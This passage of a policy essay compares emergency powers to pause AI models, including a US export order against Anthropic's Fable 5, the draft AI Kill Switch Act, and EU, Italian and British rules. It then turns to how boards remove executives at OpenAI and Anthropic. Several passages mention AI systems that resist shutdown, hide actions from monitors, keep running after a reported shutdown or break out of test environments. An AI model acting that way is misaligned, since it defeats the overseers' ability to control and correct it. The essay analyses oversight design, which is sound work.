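Officials would have needed much less evidence to justify a short pause than an indefinite shutdown. If they had asked for a 48-hour pause and named the tests they would run, Anthropic would have had much less reason to refuse, and the results could have settled most of the technical dispute.

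### Signs of politics and signs of real concern

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The two sides were still in court in June. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, celebrated the export order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic. Hegseth evidently saw the order as part of the same dispute, but the letter came from Lutnick, so Hegseth's reaction is only indirect evidence of why the government sent it.

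The government also treated Anthropic differently from its rivals, at least at first. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claimed, a policy based only on that ability would have covered that model too. But two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. This weakens the theory that officials cared only about Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch.

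Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also supplied much of Anthropic's computing power and developed AI models of its own. The shutdown could help Amazon as a competitor but hurt it as an investor, especially since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. As a large cloud company, Amazon would also suffer if criminals got better hacking tools. Because these interests conflict, it is hard to infer from them why Jassy raised the alarm.

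Jassy reportedly stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Someone who only wanted to damage Anthropic would have had less reason to say this. Executives from other technology companies also raised concerns about Fable, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. That makes it less likely that one company invented the problem, though some of the others might also have gained from a rival's difficulties.

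The way the order ended also suggests real concern. Officials restored access in stages, starting with organisations that defend critical infrastructure, and lifted the controls after 18 days. The letter had no expiry date, so a government that mainly wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept the controls in place much longer.

But the government gained more influence over Anthropic in the talks. The company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity. Under an executive order of 2 June, sharing models with the government before release was voluntary for companies. In July, Kessler said companies that did not follow this process now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

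The commitments may be good for safety, but they are concerning because Anthropic made them in private while the government was keeping its products offline, and because other companies cannot tell which of them will become conditions for everyone. If officials prolonged the shutdown to get these commitments, that was factional abuse.

On the public evidence, officials were more likely sincerely alarmed than carrying out a planned attack on Anthropic, though some may have been both worried about the jailbreak and pleased that the model was Anthropic's. Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). If he had, Congress and the courts could have examined his reasons without guessing at the motive.

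### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which would create a power designed for AI emergencies, on 23 July. The clauses below come from a draft that Lieu's office dated 13 July (U.S. Congress, 2026).

The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. A company is covered only if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year.

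Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system's output, cut off specific users or all of them, and shut the system down. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. A hospital, for example, could keep working with the earlier version.

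The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
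- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Before acting, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Their advice could improve the decision, but neither can veto it, so they would not serve as a confirming body.

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This is probably the bill's best protection against overreaction, because a court could ask why the Secretary shut down a whole model when suspending a few accounts would have been enough. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. This check would be useful because in July 2026, OpenAI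 found another copy of its experimental model running after staff had reported everything shut down.

The Secretary must also send Congress a report on the incident that names the company and describes the determination and each action ordered. The draft sets no deadline for the report and does not provide for a vote in Congress.

A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who issued the order, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary does not answer, the petition fails. A company could therefore wait a week and get no response. A fairer rule would suspend the order, or at least send the case to someone else, if the Secretary did not answer in time.

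The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court. It gives this right only to the company under the order, so a customer like the one that sued over Fable would need another legal route.

Breaking the Act's ordinary rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The department would first have to give notice and hold a hearing. Over the 18 days that the Fable controls lasted, the higher penalty could total $360 million. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model might find it cheaper to pay than to obey, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

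In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. If it does not pass before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu's party will control the House.

### Emergencies the bill would miss

The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. Officials who learned that a model was probably about to attack a power grid would have to wait until it caused a listed incident. Some listed incidents, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor, can occur before anyone is harmed. But the Secretary must still determine that one has occurred, and strong suspicion is not enough.

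The bill refers to acting on "evidence of a credible risk" only in its instructions on what the department should consider when setting technical requirements for companies. Congress could use the same phrase in the emergency clause to allow a short pause before an incident, and require proof of an incident for a longer one.

The exclusion of structured testing is an equally serious gap, because none of the four events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI's agents began their July 2026 attack inside a test, using a model the company had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, because the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the draft does not define "other structured testing".

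The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and if the government could shut down a model each time they succeeded, companies would have a reason to test less. But a better rule would exclude what a system does inside the test environment and cover anything it does outside.

The revenue test also leaves out unreleased models, even though the most dangerous systems may be ones a company uses only internally. It would probably also have excluded the agent that reached the internet from an OpenAI training environment in September.

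The bill probably would not have applied to Fable. A jailbroken model that follows a hacker's instructions is being misused, and Amazon's work might count as testing. The government could therefore have kept using "is informed" letters in cases like this even after the bill passed, unless Congress also restricted the letters.

The definition of loss of control is also too broad because it covers any goal that the developer or operator did not intend, however little harm results. If a company used a large model to handle complaints and the model started giving customers refunds to win good reviews, this could count as a loss-of-control scenario. A Secretary who wanted to put pressure on an AI company could probably find a covered incident most weeks, and only the proportionality requirement would limit the response.

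Finally, an order doesn't expire. The Secretary could leave it in place for years without producing new evidence, as presidents have done with national emergencies. To get it lifted, the company would have to win in court or offer whatever the Secretary wanted in return.

### Written reasons and a 30-day limit

The Atlantic Council's article proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model. The finding would go to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

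The proposal would also separate the people who assess a model from the people who restrict it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would review the evidence, and the export control bureau could act only on the centre's written finding. This would be a real check on the bureau, though both bodies answer to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the article, the centre also has too little money and no confirmed director.

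Companies would know in advance how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice they would get, and how to appeal. The article warns that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if it can trigger an order, so it recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on what companies volunteer.

Written findings would probably have helped most in the Fable case. Lutnick would have had to explain what the jailbreak could do, and Congress would have received the explanation by 14 June. The 30-day limit would have mattered less, because the controls ended after 18 days. A known end date could still have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks, since the company could have waited for the order to lapse instead of making concessions.

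The required finding of "broad, ongoing harm" would prevent the government from acting until the harm had begun, and nobody had publicly shown such harm from Fable. A better rule might allow a pause of a few days on written evidence of a serious risk, and require the finding of harm only for a 30-day order. The proposal also does not say who would judge whether the evidence for a renewal was new. If the department judged its own evidence, the limit on renewals could become as weak as the annual renewal requirement for American national emergencies.

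### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority used a better procedure in 2023, although it was enforcing privacy law and no lives were at risk. On 30 March, its president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority had found no clear legal basis for training ChatGPT on so much personal data and no system to keep out young children. Ten days earlier, a fault had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details.

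Under the authority's rules, the president can act alone when there is no time to convene the other members. The panel must then ratify the order at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. Otherwise, the order is void from the moment the president issued it. The panel ratified this order in April.

On 11 April the Italian regulator published conditions for lifting the order. These included requiring OpenAI to tell people how it used their data, let them object to their data being used in training, and ask users their age. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy to comply with the order and restored it on 28 April after meeting the main conditions.

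This order was much closer to a provisional pause than the Fable letter was. One official acted quickly, colleagues had to confirm the decision, and the reasons and the terms for ending it were public. The order also stayed within its intended limits, because OpenAI could block most users in one country by their internet addresses, while Anthropic had no comparable way to block users by nationality.

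The panel was not a fully independent check because the president is one of its four members. Ratification also removed the order's only automatic time limit, so the order could continue until the authority was satisfied. The case was less urgent than an AI attack would be, and the fault that exposed users' data had occurred ten days before the order.

### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk from a general-purpose AI model, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, too late for the Fable dispute, so in June it could only warn that the American controls "should not be discriminatory".

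The Act lets the Commission intervene before any harm has occurred. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU on a large scale. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending an alert, so warnings don't have to come from companies or politicians.

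However, the usual procedure is too slow for the first hours of an emergency. The Commission would normally request information, evaluate the model and perhaps hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before asking it to act. Companies usually get at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. It must then promptly review the measure, but the Commission does this review itself, and the Act does not set a fixed expiry for a restriction. Companies can challenge binding decisions in the EU's courts, but a decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

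### Britain's proposed last-resort power

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed adding a shutdown power to a British cybersecurity bill. Members of several parties backed the amendment, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early June. Peers later called for similar powers, including an "AI kill switch" proposed by the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

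*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down an AI system or a whole data centre. The Secretary of State would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that AI had helped compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. This wording suits a suspected emergency better than the American bill's, because the Secretary of State could act on strong evidence even if the suspicion later turned out to be wrong. But the amendment covers only AI available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a dangerous model that a company uses internally might again fall outside the law.

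Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to explain it in a report to Parliament and try to arrange debates in both Houses. The order would remain in force whatever the outcome of those debates, with no expiry date. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular exercises. They could not reopen after an order until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

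The amendment gives operators a right to go to court when ministers use a separate set of powers, such as closing premises, against an operator suspected of breaking the rules. The court could then change or cancel the requirements or order compensation, which might make ministers more careful. An operator that simply obeyed a shutdown order would probably have to rely on ordinary judicial review. Computer Weekly reports that ministers would give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, but the amendment requires notice only of action the government has already taken.

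The table compares the six arrangements.

| Power | Trigger | First actor | Confirmation | Expiry | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 letter | Unacceptable risk of use by certain military intelligence services | Commerce Department | None | None | No special route, though a customer sued |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | None, but must consult two officials | None | Petition within 48 hours, or appeals court within 60 days |
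| Atlantic Council proposal | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Export control bureau, on another body's finding | None after the order, but Congress gets the finding within 48 hours | 30 days, unless renewed with new evidence | Yes, under published rules |
| EU AI Act | Serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, for measures to reduce it | European Commission | None | None fixed | EU courts |
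| Italy's 2023 order | Urgent breach of data protection law | President of the authority | The authority's panel, within 30 days | Lapses if not ratified, otherwise none fixed | Italian courts |
| British amendment | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk from AI | Secretary of State | None, but reports to Parliament within seven days | None | High Court for enforcement action |

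Only Italy's order lapses unless someone other than its issuer confirms it. The United States already has a similar rule for urgent national security wiretaps. The Attorney General can authorise one immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the surveillance has to stop if the court does not approve it in time. Congress could add the same requirement to the AI Kill Switch Act. The court's judges are used to secret evidence, so the government could not argue that confirmation would expose the details of a jailbreak.

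The wiretap court usually hears only from the government and rarely refuses a request. In an AI case, the company already knows about the order, so its engineers could appear too. The judge could also ask an independent evaluator to test several companies' models for the disputed ability. For a case like Fable, seven days should be enough for a first round of those tests.

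## Removing an executive

A board that dismisses a chief executive by mistake cannot undo it as easily as a company can restart a paused model. Anthropic switched Fable 5 back on the day after the government lifted its controls, and customers could use it as before. Unlike a paused model, a dismissed executive can still phone staff, investors and reporters that afternoon, and often knows them better than the directors do.

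Dismissing an executive also transfers power, because the successor gets authority over every team, model and budget in the company. If the executive wins the job back, the directors who voted for the dismissal will probably have to leave, so a failed attempt can weaken oversight for years. A board therefore needs much stronger evidence to remove a person than to pause a system.

### How four directors fired Sam Altman

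At the start of 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had nine members, but three left during the year. Three of the remaining six worked at the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

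McCauley later testified that the outside directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that she testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single act, led to the firing. In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She told an interviewer that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, according to Fortune (2024).

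Sutskever gathered the written evidence. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, he said the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and sent it to the three directors in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

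Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), she had complained to Altman directly as early as September 2022, writing that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing chaos.

On 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day and published the news almost immediately. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that afternoon. The board announced, without giving examples, that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*).

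Altman's supporters organised quickly. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". Murati had agreed to lead the company but wanted Altman back, and her text messages indicate that she rehired him. On Sunday night, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. More than 750 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too.

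The board agreed to Altman's return on 21 November, four days after announcing his dismissal. His conditions included replacing the board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### What WilmerHale concluded

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The full report is still private, but OpenAI published a summary in March 2024.

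WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had lost trust in him, believed dismissing him would ease management problems, and did not expect it to destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop (2024), Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters that the review had found the old directors acted in good faith.

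WilmerHale was more critical of the process. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the announcement, although WilmerHale judged the announcement accurate about the decision and its reasons. The directors seem to have discussed their concerns seriously among themselves but not investigated them much.

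WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. The former directors' accounts don't necessarily conflict with this, since their main complaint was that they could not trust what Altman told them. Toner said in 2024 that this included information about the company's safety procedures. A board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports may be unable to judge whether a product is safe, even if it has no specific concern about any product.

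Toner has also said that the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them as soon as he suspected a vote. The events of that weekend suggest she was right about how hard he would fight, though they don't show that a fair hearing was impossible.

The review was not fully independent of the deal that brought Altman back. Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of that deal, so they had some reason to hope the review would support it. Sutskever, however, testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

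### Oversight or a factional move?

The directors may have been exercising justified oversight and lost because they prepared badly, or they may have been a faction that wanted control of OpenAI and described its move as oversight. Sworn evidence now supports both readings, much of it from the 2026 trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. The trial was about Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the organisation's charitable mission, not about whether the board should have fired Altman.

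Some testimony supports the directors. Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). She also testified that he had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept conduct like this even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the facts was true.

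None of the four directors took Altman's job, though we might expect a faction's leader to do so. They were not a settled group either. A few weeks earlier, Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and Sutskever testified that he had supported her leaving at one point.

But Sutskever also said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The departures earlier in 2023 gave him that chance, since four votes would not have been a majority on a board of nine. Toner also had a personal stake if Altman was trying to remove her.

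The most awkward evidence is Sutskever's testimony that, on the Saturday after the firing, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed the idea but remembered the other directors being much more supportive, especially Toner. He did not know which side had suggested it, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The directors had just lost their management team and might have seen a merger as a way to replace it. If they had planned the merger before the vote, the dismissal would look much more like a takeover, but Sutskever's testimony does not show that they did.

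Much of the remaining evidence fits either explanation, because honest overseers also need a majority and have reason to keep a plan secret from someone who could defeat it.

The quality of the evidence against Altman is a bigger problem for the board. The memo claimed that Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap. He also never asked Jason Kwon, the lawyer at the centre of the story about the safety board. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to people named in the memo, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He and Murati therefore count as less than two independent witnesses, as do two monitors that read the same faulty log.

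Oversight seems the better explanation for the vote. Murati's complaints dated from more than a year before it, and the directors gained neither jobs nor money from it. But they prepared both the case against Altman and the announcement poorly. They had good reason to investigate him, but it is much less clear that they had enough evidence to dismiss him.

The board also faced no obvious emergency. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that Sutskever thought Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", but this concern was about the long term. The public evidence does not suggest that a two-week inquiry would have led to serious harm. The directors hurried because they feared how Altman would respond, but they could have addressed that fear by suspending him.

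### What remains uncertain

Altman denies trying to deceive the board. At the trial, Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had accused Altman of lying to, misleading or deceiving them, and Altman replied that he disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in Murati's account, skipped the safety review. Sutskever had written about this in the memo, but in his deposition he said he did not know whether it had. He now thinks second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

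We also don't know whether the outside directors checked the memo before they voted. It suggested people they could talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up. WilmerHale may have answered some of these questions in its unpublished report.

The witnesses have interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever have both founded competing AI companies. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

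The staff letter is weak evidence of what employees thought of Altman. According to a report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed it because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Nobody knows how many others signed for similar reasons.

### What Delaware law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the law makes it easy for a board to dismiss a chief executive. Under the company's bylaws, directors appoint officers and can usually remove them without giving a reason. A dismissed officer may be owed severance pay under a contract, but generally cannot use the contract to keep the job.

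Removing somebody from the board is harder. In an ordinary company, usually only the shareholders can remove a director, so a dismissed chief executive who sits on the board may still attend its meetings, read confidential papers and vote. A nonprofit can set different rules, and OpenAI's directors removed Altman and Brockman from the board themselves.

A vote to remove a chief executive normally requires a quorum of a majority of the whole board, and passes with a majority of the directors present. On a board of seven, four directors could therefore meet and three of them could dismiss the chief executive. Directors can also act without a meeting by written consent, but by default every director has to sign, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block this by refusing.

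Under that default rule, four of OpenAI's six directors could not have removed Altman by signing a document without holding a valid meeting. But a nonprofit's charter can change the rule, and no judge examined the question because Altman never challenged his dismissal in court.

Bylaws often require that every director, including the one whose job is at risk, get a day or two of notice before a special meeting. If the board leaves somebody out, a court may treat the vote as void. But in 2014, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of the software company Allegro did not have to warn Eldon Klaassen, their fellow director and chief executive, before dismissing him at a regular meeting. Klaassen also argued that they had deceived him about the meeting, but the court ruled that he had lost the right to object because he had seemed to accept the decision for months before challenging it.

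Secrecy is riskier when the executive controls enough votes to replace the board. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer*, a 2002 case, directors planned to take control of the company without telling its chief executive, who could have removed them if he had known. A Delaware judge cancelled what they had done. Executives with special founder shares might also argue that secrecy kept them from using their votes to stop the board.

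If two people both claim to be chief executive, either can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide which of them holds the office. The court usually rules within weeks or a few months. In the meantime, it can order the company not to do anything unusual, such as selling a division. The judge considers whether the board's vote was valid and leaves the wisdom of the dismissal to the directors. Even a ruling within weeks would have come too late for OpenAI in 2023, when the crisis ended in less than a week.

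### How a lawful vote can fail

A company needs people, money and computers, and the board may not control any of them. The firing at OpenAI put at risk a deal in which employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors, at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

Suppose an engineer expected to receive $2 million from the sale and thought there was a 30% chance that the company would collapse unless Altman returned (both numbers are invented). The expected loss was $600,000, and signing the letter carried almost no risk, especially after most colleagues had signed, so even an engineer who agreed with the board had a strong reason to sign.

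Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave much more credible by offering them all jobs. It also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and it had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. The staff could therefore have continued similar work at Microsoft, leaving the nonprofit with a legally valid board but few employees. California law does not generally let companies stop employees from joining a competitor, so the directors could not have prevented this with a contract.

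The board also failed to secure Murati's support. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati would serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she seemed not to understand that this depended largely on her. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see who would win, when her own support could have decided it. The board had chosen a temporary leader who was unwilling to defend the dismissal, even though she had supplied much of the evidence for it.

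A board can prepare for some of these problems long before any dispute. It can arrange for share sales to go ahead on a fixed date regardless of who runs the company. It can check that the company's cloud supplier cannot end the contract over a change in leadership, and buy computing from more than one supplier. These arrangements are hard to negotiate during a crisis, and if a board suddenly asks for them, the executive may guess that it is considering a removal.

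### Who could remove whom at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. An agreement with California's attorney general gives the Foundation authority to appoint and remove every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

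The company's board can dismiss the chief executive, and if it refuses, the Foundation can replace it with directors who will. On paper, this could take a day or two, depending on the notice the bylaws require. But many of the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation may be reluctant to overrule the company. A chief executive who sat on the Foundation's board would also normally get notice of its meeting.

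In return for not objecting to the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general required the Foundation to have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The company also agreed to warn Delaware before making major changes to its governance. Neither attorney general can directly dismiss an executive, but they can go to court to enforce the agreements.

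The Foundation has a financial reason to hesitate. It owns 26% of the company, and a lawyer for OpenAI told the jury in May 2026 that this stake was worth about $200 billion. If dismissing the chief executive cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

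The Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is a useful alternative to removing an executive because the committee can stop a dangerous release without deciding who should run the company. The old board had no committee with a comparable written power in 2023, though the full board could give orders to management. However, the committee depends on the company for much of its information.

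### Who could remove whom at Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Its board has seven seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

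If all seven seats were filled, the four directors the Trust elects could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive over the objections of the other three. The Trust could not dismiss him itself, so if those directors refused to act, it would have to replace them and wait for a new vote. Amodei could also stay on the board after losing his job, because the founders' share controls his seat.

The pseudonymous *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in early October. Under the company charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote, so if the directors had split three to three over whether to dismiss Amodei, he could have cast the deciding vote to keep his own job. A court might well have objected, and Anthropic may have changed the rule when it went public. Still, a trust should keep its seats filled if its power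 of removal is to be credible.

The Trust also had a vacancy among its own five trustees in late October, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The trustees included former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who had joined that month. They may be good judges of character and evidence, but they would have to rely on others for the details of a technical emergency.

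Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders hold a separate class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. Anthropic's staff could help defeat the board by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave. This might protect the company from reckless trustees, or a popular executive from a justified dismissal.

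| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |
| Remove the directors who protect the chief executive | The Foundation can remove all of them | The Trust can remove the four it elects |
| Remove the chief executive from the board | The Foundation | The founders' share controls the seat |
| Fastest route on paper | Hours to days | Hours to days if the board is willing, longer if the Trust must first replace directors |
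| Main way to defeat the vote | Staff, investors and suppliers threaten to leave | The same, or founders and employees overrule the Trust |

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the founders' share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group that owns it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve three-year terms that end at different times. This could slow changes to the board.

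The Trust elected both members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in the filing requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Without such a rule, directors might feel they had to choose between accepting a release and dismissing the person who ordered it. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominations and governance committee and should leave the room if it ever discusses his future.

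Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply it with computing power. They could therefore pressure its directors without casting a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI.

### Taking one decision away

A board that distrusts an executive on a single issue can take that decision away from them, which is called recusal. Suppose a chief executive wants to keep an agent running because its results are due before a share sale. The board could give the decision to the safety committee and tell the duty staff in writing to ignore any contrary order from the chief executive. The executive would keep the rest of the job, so the directors would gain little from inventing a conflict of interest.

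Recusal protects against biased decisions, but it may do little about informal influence. The engineers who advise the committee still depend on the executive for promotions, and they may guess what the executive wants to hear. An executive can also define the decision narrowly, for example by leaving the release to the committee but keeping control of the tests it relies on. The board should therefore extend the recusal to the evidence, and have someone outside the executive's chain of command choose the tests and send the results directly to the committee.

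OpenAI has used a permanent version of this. Altman was an original member of its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, but left that September, when OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body.

### Suspending the executive on full pay

Suspension is the closest equivalent to pausing a model. The executive temporarily loses access to company systems and the authority to give orders, but keeps the title and salary. Full pay shows that the board has not reached a conclusion and reduces the financial harm of a mistaken suspension. Suspension is most useful when the executive might destroy evidence, punish witnesses or obstruct an urgent response.

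The suspension should have an expiry date. For example, the chief executive could return automatically after 14 days unless the directors voted for an extension or dismissal. Otherwise, directors who lack the evidence to dismiss a rival could keep them suspended until everyone got used to the replacement.

Before it acts, the board should name a deputy and get their written agreement to serve for the whole period. Murati's example shows why the deputy should not also be a main witness. She would have had a reason to exaggerate her complaints if she had wanted the job permanently, and she had a reason to play down her part in Altman's removal because she wanted him back. Emergency constitutions separate the people who declare an emergency from those who gain power from it, and a company can do the same by choosing a deputy who did not bring the complaint. The deputy should be ineligible to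 become permanent chief executive for at least a year.

A suspended executive can still organise against the board. The terms of the suspension could forbid contact with witnesses, but stopping someone from talking to friends and investors for two weeks would be unfair and probably impossible. The board can respond by telling staff that it has not made a final decision, when the inquiry will end, and that their pay and shares will not change in the meantime. OpenAI's employees in 2023 had to choose between Altman and a board that had already removed him. A short suspension would have given them less reason to resign at once, though Microsoft might still have offered to hire them.

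A suspension can also become a dismissal in practice. Customers may delay contracts and investors may demand a permanent leader, especially if the allegation leaks. So the board still needs credible evidence before suspending anyone, though less than for a dismissal.

### An outside inquiry with a deadline

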